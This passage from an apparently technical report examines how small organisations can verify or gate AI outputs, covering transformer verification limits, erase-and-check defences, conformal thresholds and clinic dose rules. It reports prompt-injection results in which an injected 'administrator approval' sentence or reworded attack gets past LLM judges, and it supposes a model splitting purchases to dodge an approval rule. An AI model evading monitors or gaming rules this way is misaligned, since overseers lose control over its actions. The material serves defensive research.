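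Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes. That could allow proofs about somewhat larger networks, but the gap to a frontier model would remain enormous. At four bytes per parameter, the usual precision in these experiments, Large 4's parameters would fill 88 such cards before the verifier calculated any bounds.

### Questions about every possible text

The properties in the competition cover limited ranges of numerical inputs, such as five measurements for an aircraft. A language model accepts any text, so a proof that it never recommends 240 mg for a 12 kg child would have to cover every way of describing that child and anything else the message might contain.

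In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the basic question behind such proofs, which is whether any text makes a given transformer produce a given output. They showed that this question is undecidable for a class of transformers common in theoretical research, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every transformer in the class. Their proof converts each puzzle about laying patterned tiles into a transformer that accepts a text only if the text describes a valid solution to the puzzle. A solution can be arbitrarily large, and no program can determine for every such puzzle whether one exists.

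Real models have limits that make the question decidable. One is a maximum text length. If a limit of 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 to the measured size of the problem, the problem is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks. If the limit adds only its number of digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, a class that includes much harder problems. The other limit is that computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that this also makes the question decidable, but conclude that a sound, complete and automatic method would still be impractical in general.

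Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, explain part of the difficulty. They study a simplified transformer in which each attention calculation selects a single position in the text. Even a small transformer of this kind can check that a text counts correctly up to an enormous number, roughly

$$2^{2^{n}}$$

where *n* grows with the size of the transformer. For *n* = 5 this is 4.3 billion, and for *n* = 6 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The shortest text that triggers a particular output can therefore be astronomically long, and a search through shorter texts would never find it. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a text exists is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, every method then needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

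The same result holds for deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. This matters to an organisation that wants to know whether an updated model behaves like the old one. In general, proving that two models are equivalent is no easier than proving a property of one model.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular model could be much easier to analyse. ReLU verification is NP-complete too, yet three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance. The theory rules out a general method that always gives an answer, but useful proofs about a language model may still be possible. Sälzer and colleagues point out that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods. However, these methods prove little about large models because their bounds are loose.

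Limiting the length of texts does not make it feasible to check every possible one either. With an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 texts of only ten tokens. Mistral lists a maximum of 1 million tokens for Large 4, and there are 10^5,000,000 texts of that length.

### No formula for harm, and no access to the weights

A verifier needs a precise property to prove, such as "the dose is at most 15 mg per kilogram." A property like "the reply is not harmful" isn't precise, because the advice "take two tablets now" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another who took two an hour ago.

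A developer could train a second network to score how harmful each reply is, and try to prove that the score always stays below a threshold. The proof would have to cover both networks, and it would certify as safe any harmful reply that the second network wrongly scored below the threshold. Gates that rely on a model to interpret text have a similar weakness.

If a property of a single reply is precise enough to prove, a gate can usually check each reply for it at far lower cost than a proof about the model. Such a proof is still more useful for properties that compare several answers, such as monotonicity, or when someone needs a good proposal immediately.

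Verifying the model also requires its weights. A small organisation usually accesses a closed model over the internet and sees only its replies, and the provider may replace the model without changing its name. Even open weights are hard for a clinic to use. Large 4 would need about a terabyte of storage at one byte per parameter, and downloading it at 10 megabits a second would take nearly ten days.

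In principle, a provider could prove some facts about its model without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a cryptographic proof that a reply came from a particular model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took up to 15 minutes per reply. A clinic could use such a proof to check that the provider had not swapped the model, but the proof would not show that the reply was safe.

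### Narrower guarantees

Some researchers no longer try to cover every possible text and instead prove guarantees about limited changes to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) addresses attacks that add meaningless-looking tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

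If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method catches the altered request whenever the filter would have caught the original. The guarantee does not cover requests whose original form the filter misses, or attackers who reword the whole request.

The cost depends on where the extra tokens may appear. For up to 20 tokens at the end, the filter has to check 21 versions. If the attacker may scatter just three tokens anywhere in a prompt that then has 100, the number of versions is

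$$1 + 100 + \binom{100}{2} + \binom{100}{3} = 166{,}751$$

If each check takes a tenth of a second, the first case takes 2.1 seconds and the second 4.6 hours. More checks also block more harmless prompts. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless versions, independently of each other, 21 checks would reject 19 per cent of harmless prompts. The true figure would probably be lower because the versions resemble one another.

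Statistical bounds apply to models of any size, because the tester needs only the replies. As with the small drone networks, 459 tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that a model fails in at most 1 per cent of similar cases. The table shows what it would cost to test Mistral's Large 4 against stricter limits. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens read and $2.10 per million written. The table assumes that each prompt has 1,000 tokens, each reply has 200, and a reviewer spends a minute on each reply.

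| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Price of the replies | Time to review them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| above 1 in 100 | 459 | $0.51 | 8 hours |
| above 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | $52 | 770 hours |
| above 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | $5,200 | 77,000 hours |

A charity could afford even the number of replies in the last row, but one person would need about 38 years to review them. A second model could review them instead, but the bound would then apply only to failures that the second model recognises.

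A bound of this kind also holds only for prompts chosen at random from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it, however rare such prompts are. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, by Chaudhary and colleagues, makes this limitation explicit by bounding the probability of a biased reply over a stated distribution of prompts, including some with random text in front of the question. Its certificates don't require access to the weights, so an outsider can produce them for a closed model.

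Proofs about transformers exist for very small ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a program can try all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. To shorten the proofs, the researchers studied how the networks find the largest number and used that knowledge to avoid most of this computation.

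"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a small transformer's accuracy. The shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, although a better understanding of the network could tighten them. Much of the difficulty came from small, apparently random errors in the network's calculations. A short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these errors all add up, although in reality they mostly cancel out. A frontier model has far more places where such errors can build up, and nobody understands its calculations well enough to write the proof. For a small organisation, the main expense would be years of specialist research, and a new version of the model could make much of that work useless.

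### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers think that strong guarantees for powerful AI are still possible if the proof is about something other than the weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

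The proof may be about a plan or controller that the AI has produced, so the AI itself can remain a black box. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach and directed by Dalrymple. The programme planned to use advanced AI to help build world models and proofs, and a "gatekeeper" to allow only actions with an adequate guarantee, in areas such as electricity networks. The gatekeeper is similar to the clinic's gate, but works on a much larger scale and adds a model of the consequences.

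Supporters have a good economic argument. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is usually easy and a small program can do it, so an organisation doesn't have to trust the AI that found the proof. As AI gets better at mathematics, proofs should become cheaper while the checker stays the same. Tegmark and Omohundro made a similar case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They also suggested that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

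In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give certainty about symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve bodies, laboratories and societies that nobody can model accurately enough. Nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail either. He thinks more intelligent AI would not solve this, because much of what is missing is data about the world.

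The clinic's invented drug shows what is at stake. Suppose a child receives *d* milligrams every six hours, and the body eliminates half of the drug every *h* hours. In this simple world model, the amount in the body never exceeds

$$\frac{d}{1-2^{-6/h}}$$

With doses of 180 mg and *h* = 6, the maximum is 360 mg. If the doctor has set a limit of 400 mg, the proof takes one line. But in a child whose kidneys work poorly, *h* might be 12. The same doses could then build up to 615 mg, and the proof would not cover that child.

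Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for everything that might happen. If the clinic assumed only that *h* is at most 12, the largest dose that keeps every such child below 400 mg would be 117 mg, less than the 120 mg minimum for a 12 kg child. The guarantee would be much more reliable, but it would leave no dose the clinic could give. Measuring kidney function would solve this, which supports Dickson's point about data.

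How far the approach can go therefore depends on whether a model of the environment can be both cautious enough to trust and precise enough to permit useful actions. Engineers can build such a model for a water tank, and they came close for the wheeled robot after adjusting its controller on the real machine. Nobody knows how to start modeling the effects of a persuasive text on its readers this way. The word "guaranteed" makes the two sides' disagreement about neural networks seem larger than it is, since neither relies on a complete proof about the weights of a frontier model.

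### A gate costs the same for any model

The clinic's dose gate performs the same dozen or so operations whether the proposal comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters or one with 2.8 trillion, because the computation a check needs depends on the rules and the size of the proposal. The exhaustive test of the gate also stays valid when the clinic changes models, whereas a proof about the model's weights would have to be redone.

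A more capable model may still increase the total time spent on checks, because its owner will probably let it do more. At a millisecond per check, checking 40,000 actions a day would take only 40 seconds of computing. But if the gate escalated one in ten, as in the clinic, and each case took five minutes, people would spend 333 hours a day on reviews. The proposals may also become more complicated. A gate can compare a dose with a limit, but if the model proposes a 500-line program, no simple rule can determine everything the program will do.

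The larger problem is that a more capable model may find harmful actions that no rule covers. Suppose a company requires approval for purchases above 5,000 euros. To avoid delays, a model could split an order for 12,000 euros into three orders of 4,000. If the company adds a monitor for the total spent with each supplier, the model could then use three suppliers. It could do this without any bad intention, just by being good at finding the fastest permitted way to complete its task.

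In medicine, a combination of drugs can be dangerous even when each drug is within its own dose limits. A clinic that stocks 60 drugs has 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible groups of three. Published lists cover many known interactions between two drugs, but information on groups of three is much scarcer.

The gate guarantees only that every action follows the rules, and that guarantee still holds in all these cases. But the model's chance of finding a harmful action among those the rules permit changes. If one permitted plan in a million does serious harm, a model choosing at random would almost never pick it, but a model that searches well for the cheapest plan could pick it every time if that plan is the cheapest. A record of safe operation with a weaker model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe behind the same gate.

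The best protection is to keep the set of permitted actions small enough for people to examine its worst cases. If the clinic's gate allows only six drugs, each within a fixed dose range, a doctor can ask for each drug what would happen if a child who didn't need it received the maximum dose. The answers apply to any model the clinic might use, however capable. If one of these outcomes is unacceptable, the clinic can require a second person to approve that drug. Nobody can list the worst cases this way for an agent that may write any email and open any website.

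## Rules that depend on facts a model has to read

A doctor can think through the worst cases for six drugs, but some of the resulting rules depend on facts that are harder to establish than a dose. Suppose the clinic also treats adults, and one of its drugs can harm an unborn child. The doctor adds the rule "block this drug if the patient is pregnant", which the gate can check with a single comparison. But the only record of the pregnancy may be a line in a hurried note, such as "missed two periods, home test positive", which a language model has to read.

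Ray calls such conditions semantic predicates, because their truth depends on what a text means. The proof about the gate covers only the step from the facts to the verdict, so a misread fact can lead to a wrong verdict, just as a mistyped weight can. If the model misses one pregnancy in ten, the gate will allow the drug for one in ten of the pregnant patients for whom the model proposes it.

The risk of misreading at least one fact grows with the number of facts a rule needs. If a model reads each of sixteen facts correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all sixteen right in 72 per cent of cases.

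### Sixteen facts about a conversation

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a gate with sixteen facts for the replies of mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the research team, corrected and finalised its four rules:

- A reply must contain a recognised crisis number if the user is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm.
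- It must suggest a licensed professional if the user's condition is moderate or worse.
- It must never give a dose or instructions for a medicine it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or eating disorders, it must not give numerical targets or approve of the behaviour.

Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads fifteen of the sixteen facts, such as whether the user mentions a lethal method. A fixed program determines the other by searching the reply for the American emergency numbers 988 and 911. An SMT solver proved seven properties of the rules, and a test covered all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

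Clinicians can edit the rules because the solver can recheck them within seconds. For example, the trainees' first ratings showed that "self-harm" was ambiguous. One trainee decided that self-injury without suicidal intent should require a crisis number, but an eating disorder alone should not. The team added this to the rules, and the solver proved the exception worked as intended.

For comparison, the same language model also served as a judge, which received the full text of the rules and gave its verdict directly.

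| Measure | Gate | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms under the crisis-number rule | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed violations of that rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in conversations chosen as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Replies with a crisis number that it reported as lacking one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Time per conversation | 14 s | 4 s |

The judge raised fewer false alarms and was faster. The misses are too few to compare, since 2 out of 13 is consistent with a true miss rate from about 4 to 42 per cent. The gate could not make the error in the fourth row, because a text search supplies that fact. But when Lyu and colleagues separately prompted the model to check those 55 replies for a crisis number, it found one in 54. The model could read the fact but did not apply the rule to it correctly, which supports leaving the rules to a fixed program.

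A second test showed how much the results depend on how the model reads the facts. It used 500 health questions that sound risky but that at least four of seven safety models had judged harmless. After the team revised both the rules and the questions the model answers to establish the facts, blocked replies rose from 30 to 80. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 blocks. Most of the increase therefore came from rewording the model's questions, and the solver could not have detected this because it checks only the rules.

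The cause was easy to find because the gate records the facts and rules behind each verdict. In 56 conversations, the model's answer to a reworded question about acute distress was "undetermined", and the gate treats an undetermined danger sign as present. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their gate is not ready for use.

### Trading misses for false blocks

A model can also give a score or grade instead of a plain yes or no, and the clinic then chooses which grades to block. Suppose a model grades each note by how likely a pregnancy is, with these invented results:

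| Grade | Share of pregnant patients | Share of other patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| likely | 80% | 5% |
| possible | 15% | 25% |
| unlikely | 5% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only on "likely", it misses 20 per cent of pregnancies and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of other patients. If it also blocks on "possible", it misses only 5 per cent of pregnancies but wrongly blocks 30 per cent of other patients. It has to block everyone to catch the remaining pregnancies.

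No other rule based on these grades has fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. A rule that blocked "unlikely" instead of "possible" would catch fewer pregnancies and block many more other patients. Ray applies Neyman and Pearson's 1933 theorem that the best rule first blocks the cases in which a violation is most likely relative to a permitted action. The best rule with a miss rate of 10 per cent, for instance, would block "likely" and a random two thirds of "possible", with false blocks for about 22 per cent of other patients. A deterministic gate cannot block a random share of a grade, because it has to treat identical cases alike.

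A vote or an extra layer of rules that uses only the grades cannot beat this limit either. The clinic needs new information, such as a pregnancy test. A better model might also find more evidence in the same note, but no model can reliably detect a pregnancy that the note gives no sign of.

Even when a model has the information it needs, it may not use it. In one of Ray's experiments, models judged the risk of the same proposed action twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from an untrusted document. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version the higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

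Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attacks. Ray measured the probability that each judge scored a random attack higher than a random legitimate task, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. With so few attacks, the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.1 or more, so it doesn't show that the judges are equally good. The judges also saw the instructions without context, which made judging harder.

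A product's label is not much help in choosing a judge. Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety filtering, caught 85 per cent of violations in a small set that Ray assembled but only 54 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks, with similar false-block rates. A small organisation should therefore test a judge on its own kind of violation, at the miss rate it needs.

### Blocking changes the next proposal

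Even a good test on recorded cases can mislead, because recordings made without a gate don't show what happens after a block. Suppose two AI agents behave identically when nothing stops them, but after a block, one gives up and the other tries a different forbidden action. Their recordings look the same, but the second agent has to be blocked much more often. Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings and the judge's scores can always tell these cases apart. A health worker might also react to a block by rewording the note until the drug goes through.

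Ray therefore tested an agent against hidden instructions meant to misdirect it, running it 949 times each with and without a gate. A gate using the 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. But it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those five, a block had apparently led the agent to take different actions, which allowed the attack to work.

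Another judge, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, had scored fairly well on the recorded instructions, at 0.813. At its strictest setting in the live banking tasks, it blocked 35 per cent of actions, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs, which could be due to chance. A lower threshold might have stopped more attacks, but an organisation can find out only by running the whole system with the gate on.

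### A threshold with a certificate

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum average miss rate, however accurate the judge is. The clinic collects notes from pregnant patients for whom the model proposed the drug. These are labelled violations, cases that someone has confirmed the gate should block. The model scores each note from 0 to 100 for signs of pregnancy.

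Suppose there are 19 such notes and the lowest score is 34. The clinic sets the gate to block at 34 or above. If the next pregnant patient comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The gate misses her only if her score is the lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 1 in 20.

With 18 notes, the same argument gives 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent, which is over the limit. The only rule the method can then certify is to block everyone. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 notes. In general, with *n* labelled violations and a maximum miss rate τ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

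$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\tau \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is zero, the gate blocks everything.

| Labelled violations | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 1% |
|---:|---|---|
| 18 | block everything | block everything |
| 19 | lowest score | block everything |
| 39 | second lowest | block everything |
| 99 | fifth lowest | lowest score |
| 199 | tenth lowest | second lowest |

The method doesn't limit false blocks. With only 19 notes, the vaguest one sets the threshold, so if it scores 3, the gate will block nearly everyone. With 99 notes, the clinic can ignore the four lowest scores. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to summaries of medical texts, gives the same rule as a formula: with *n* examples, (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) must not exceed the limit. The extra one allows for the next, unknown case.

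Ray calibrated 23 judges on half of the 35 AgentDojo attacks, which gave at most 18 examples. That was so few that every judge had to block everything to meet a 5 per cent limit. With a 10 per cent limit, Gemma 2 missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate tasks.

The limit also applies to each decision separately. If an agent takes 20 actions in a run and the chance of a violation in the whole run must be at most 5 per cent, Ray's method divides the limit by 20. Each action then has a limit of 0.25 per cent, which requires at least 399 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division but requires a representative collection of complete runs.

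### What the 5 per cent averages over

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal, meaning it holds on average over future cases and over all the sets of examples the clinic might have collected. A clinic may happen to collect 19 unusually clear notes and set its threshold too high. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how widely the true rate can vary when there are few examples. The rate follows a beta distribution, which the clinic can use to calculate its risk.

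With 19 notes and the lowest score as the threshold, the probability that the true miss rate is above 10 per cent is

$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$$

so about one clinic in seven would miss more than twice the advertised share of pregnancies. With 99 notes and the fifth-lowest score, the probability falls to about 2.5 per cent. A clinic that wants 95 per cent confidence that its own miss rate is at most 5 per cent needs 59 notes, even with the lowest score as its threshold.

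The average miss rate can also be low when the model does badly on one group of patients. If one pregnant patient in twenty has a note in a second language, and the model misses all of these patients, the overall miss rate can still be 5 per cent. The clinic could calibrate separately for each language, but it would then need 19 notes from each group.

### When the certificate stops applying

The ranking argument assumes that new cases resemble the calibration examples. If the clinic introduces a new form, or its new nurse writes shorter notes, pregnant patients may start to get lower scores and the 5 per cent figure no longer applies. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied thresholds from one dataset to another, on tasks that included finding names in text and answering questions. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among the answers the system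 accepted exceeded the limit.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, reports that thresholds set separately for each field of a request stayed within a 2 per cent limit in all 24 tests with unfamiliar tools. But when a detector lost access to the attackers' exact wording, which it relied on, an old threshold let the violation rate reach 60 per cent in the worst case. Setting the threshold again on new examples cut the rate to at most 0.06 per cent.

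Deliberate manipulation is harder to handle, because an attacker can look for wording that lowers the score. Ray extended each of the 35 attacks with a short sentence claiming an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, this clearly raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2's miss rate rose from 23 to 80 per cent.

An organisation could set a stricter limit to allow for manipulation if it knew the most that any wording could raise the miss rate. Testing a few sentences gives only a lower bound on that increase, and Ray lists finding the maximum reliably as an open problem. Rules about amounts and recorded approvals don't have this weakness, because the gate doesn't use the judge for them.

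### Can a small organisation collect the examples?

Suppose the model proposes the risky drug four times a day, and one in twenty of those patients is pregnant. The clinic then sees one violation every five working days, so it needs 95 working days to collect 19 and about two years to collect 99. Ten clinics could together collect 99 in ten weeks, but the guarantee would then apply to the average over all ten.

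The clinic also can't use only the pregnancies that the model or the worker noticed, because those are the easy cases and would set the threshold too high. It has to test every patient in the sample, which means 380 pregnancy tests to find 19 pregnancies. At that point it makes more sense to give the test result directly to the gate rather than use the model to detect pregnancy.

Calibration is more useful where cases are common and there is no simple test. If a charity sends 500 emails a day and one in fifty wrongly contains personal data, it can collect 99 violations in about ten working days. Someone has to read roughly 5,000 emails, which takes 28 hours at 20 seconds each. The charity can reuse the labelled emails when it changes the model, as long as its emails have not changed much and the new model was not trained on the labelled ones.

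The labels may be uncertain. For 14 of 94 messages, Lyu and colleagues' two trainees disagreed on whether the crisis-number rule was relevant. A certificate based on such labels bounds how often the gate misses what one person would call a violation.

### Getting the facts another way

With structured entry, the worker answers a direct question, so the model doesn't have to interpret a note. For pregnancy, the form could offer "yes", "no" and "not established", with none preselected. This prevents the model's reading errors, but the worker can still make mistakes, and the patient may not know she is pregnant. If the question takes five seconds, asking it before each of 40 suggestions a day takes just over three minutes.

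A program can sometimes extract the fact a rule depends on exactly from the text. Lyu and colleagues used a search for 988 and 911, and its result never changed when they repeated the test with random variation in the model's output, although the answers for other facts did. But the search misses every other helpline, including all those outside the United States. A charity could search its emails for account numbers in the same way, but a search would not detect a description of someone's illness.

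Double entry is better suited to numbers such as a child's weight. If two people read the scales and enter the weight independently, and each mistypes one weight in a hundred, their entries will disagree in about one case in fifty, and both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. This catches a worker who types 21 kg for a 12 kg child, but it doesn't catch faulty scales, and it fails if the second person copies the first entry.

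Two models are less reliable as double readers, because they often make the same mistakes. If each misses 10 per cent of violations and the gate blocks whenever either raises an alarm, the gate may still miss 10 per cent, because both models may miss the same ones. Ray tested two judges on 34 attacks, choosing the most effective of 12 rewordings for each attack. For 41 per cent of the attacks, a single rewording got past both.

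A person can also confirm what the model has read, ideally by asking the patient, since a second look at a vague note adds little. To limit the work, the clinic might send only doubtful cases to a person, but Kotte shows that this has a minimum cost. If a model makes 24 errors in 100 answers and the clinic accepts at most 10 per cent, then even a perfect selection of doubtful cases must remove *x* errors such that

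$$\frac{24-x}{100-x} \le 0.10$$

which gives *x* ≥ 15.6. In Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters had this error rate when finding names in news articles. One with 3 billion had an error rate of 42 per cent, so a person would have to handle at least 36 answers in 100. Real selection is imperfect, so the actual number would be higher.

The clinic also has to decide what the gate does when a fact remains unknown. Lyu and colleagues compared three policies on the same 500 replies:

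| If a fact is undetermined | Blocked | Allowed, some with an added referral | Sent to a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| assume the more dangerous answer | 80 | 420 | 0 |
| ignore it | 24 | 476 | 0 |
| ask a person | 13 | 56 | 431 |

Under the first policy, the gate also added advice to see a professional to 364 of the 420 replies it allowed, nearly always because the user's level of distress or impairment was undetermined. The trainees saw these drawbacks and still chose to keep that policy. There is no evidence yet on whether it catches crises that the others would miss. At one minute per case, a person would need more than seven hours to apply the third policy to 500 replies. These problems may arise partly because the model had no instructions on whether to answer "none" or "undetermined" when a message gave no sign of distress, so clearer instructions might reduce the drawbacks of all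 three policies.

Treating unknown facts as dangerous helps only when the model marks them as unknown. If it wrongly labels a patient "not pregnant", the gate allows the drug under every policy in the table. For this drug, the doctor could instead write the rule "block unless the record shows a negative pregnancy test from today". A test can be wrong early in a pregnancy, and someone still has to record it correctly, but the gate no longer depends on a model's reading of the note. The clinic would need about four tests a day, because the rule applies only to patients for whom the model proposes the drug.

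## The cost of writing, proving and maintaining the rules

A gate can check in microseconds whether a record shows a negative pregnancy test from today. But first a doctor has to decide how recent the test must be, and a programmer has to write and test the rule. Someone also has to revise it whenever the guidance changes. For a small organisation, this work usually costs far more than the device and its electricity.

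### From a guideline to a rule

Suppose the guideline for the clinic's invented drug contains five instructions. Koch offers six questions for deciding which of them a gate can enforce. Does the clinic have to prevent the harm before the action happens? Can a machine observe the necessary facts beforehand? Is the rule precise? Can the gate apply it without much social or ethical judgement? Would a mistake be hard to undo? Will the log show clearly what happened? If the rule is vague or no machine can observe the facts, the instruction is a poor candidate for a gate, however serious the harm.

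| Instruction | Suitability for a gate | Where the clinic puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Give 10 to 15 mg per kg in each dose | high | gate |
| Give no more than 60 mg per kg in 24 hours | high, if staff record every dose | monitor and gate |
| Reduce the dose if kidney function is poor | low, until a doctor defines "poor" and "reduce" | gate, after that decision |
| Record every dose and who gave it | medium to high | automatic log and regular audits |
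| Treat only if the benefits outweigh the risks | low | the health worker's judgement |

Koch describes the criteria as heuristic and has not tested them on working systems.

The next step is to write each enforceable instruction in a fixed form with seven parts. For the single-dose rule, they could be:

| Part | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | the dosing model |
| Action | recommend a single dose |
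| What it affects | a child's treatment |
| Condition | 10 to 15 mg per kg of the weight measured today |
| Decision | allow or block; escalate if there is no weight |
| Evidence | a log entry with the weight, dose, verdict and rule version |
| Owner | the clinic's senior doctor |

The last two parts, the log entry and the owner, matter most once the rule is in use. People need the log entry to tell why the gate blocked a dose, and the rule needs an owner whose job is to notice when the guideline changes.

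Some rules become unnecessary if the clinic restricts what the model can propose. Koch notes that a list of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce if a purchasing agent has access only to purchasing tools. Similarly, a clinic can remove a drug it doesn't stock from the tablet, and then it doesn't have to maintain a dose rule for that drug.

The kidney instruction leaves a doctor to choose a test, a cut-off and a reduced dose, and to decide how old a test result may be and whether a result exactly at the cut-off counts as poor. A language model could draft the code, but the guideline doesn't contain these decisions. Even where the text is complete, its ambiguity can cause errors. CRA's *Beyond Code Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems with AI at Scale* (2026), a report on a computing research workshop, found that current code models lose meaning when they turn ordinary language into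 code.

Rules from different sources can also conflict. Suppose the regional hospital limits every single dose of the drug to 500 mg. The guideline's minimum for a patient of 55 kg is 550 mg, so a gate that enforced both rules would block every dose for that patient. An exhaustive test would find 100 such weights, from 50.1 to 60.0 kg. The programmer shouldn't guess which rule takes priority. If the doctor chooses the hospital's limit, the condition becomes

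$$\min(10w,\,500) \le d \le \min(15w,\,500)$$

and every patient above 50 kg gets exactly 500 mg.

### How much assurance to pay for

The clinic can check its finished rules in several ways. The labour figures in this table are rough assumptions for a dozen dose rules.

| Method | What it covers | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive test | every single-dose case | half a day |
| Solver analysis of the rules | conflicts, rules that never apply, differences between versions | one day |
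| Bounded model checking | the monitor's code for every sequence of up to eight doses | several days |
| Machine-checked proof | sequences of any length | several weeks for a specialist without AI |

The exhaustive test is enough for the single-dose rules. The 24-hour monitor is harder to test because it stores the times and amounts of up to six recent doses, which have too many combinations to try one by one. Bounded model checking instead turns the program's first few steps into one large logical formula, and a solver searches for any sequence of that length that breaks the rule.

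Checking only short sequences of doses can miss a bug. Suppose the monitor counts doses to decide which of its six entries to overwrite, and the programmer stores the count in a single byte, which returns to zero after 255. The monitor will overwrite the wrong entry at the 257th dose. A child on long-term treatment with four doses a day would reach that dose in about two months, but a check of eight doses would miss the bug.

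A proof about the actual code would reveal the bug, because it has to cover any number of doses. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and a small program inside the assistant checks every step. A proof about an idealised monitor with unlimited whole numbers would miss the bug. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, therefore start from production code written in Rust. Their tools translate it into Lean, where AI systems help complete the proofs. The translation then becomes part of the trusted base.

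The best-known example of how much work such proofs used to take is seL4, a small operating system kernel. It has 8,700 lines of C, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) puts its main proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a more usual range of 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code and notes that large projects often take years. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and its developers thought they could repeat the work in 8.

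These figures are hard to scale down to a clinic. According to the same essay, the limited data available suggest that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. Assuming seL4 has about 10,000 lines and a person works 1,700 hours a year, a 100-line gate would take 3.4 hours to prove on that basis, or 340 hours if effort grew in proportion to the code. The lower figure is unrealistic for a newcomer, who would need longer than that just to learn the proof assistant.

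*Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain company Category Labs, describes a proof closer to the clinic's scale. The company proved, for a model of its system, that any transaction the system accepts will be able to pay its fees. Like the clinic's daily limit, this rule depends on a running balance. The proof, done without AI in July 2025, took four person-weeks.

Changing verified software can also take a lot of work. Donaldson reports that adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of work on the proofs. He also reports that at AWS, with tools that use a solver to complete proofs automatically, a small, seemingly unrelated edit could make a working proof fail. Engineers on AWS's verified authorization engine found that this problem got worse as the code grew, until it delayed releases.

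### What 454 theorems cover

A small organisation can avoid most of this work by using software that someone else has verified, but it needs to know what the proof covers. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) presents 454 theorems, in 12,000 lines of Rocq, about a gate for AI workflows. The gate applies four checks, including one for trust and one for permission, before a workflow can use memory, consult a language model or call an outside tool, and it records the action afterwards.

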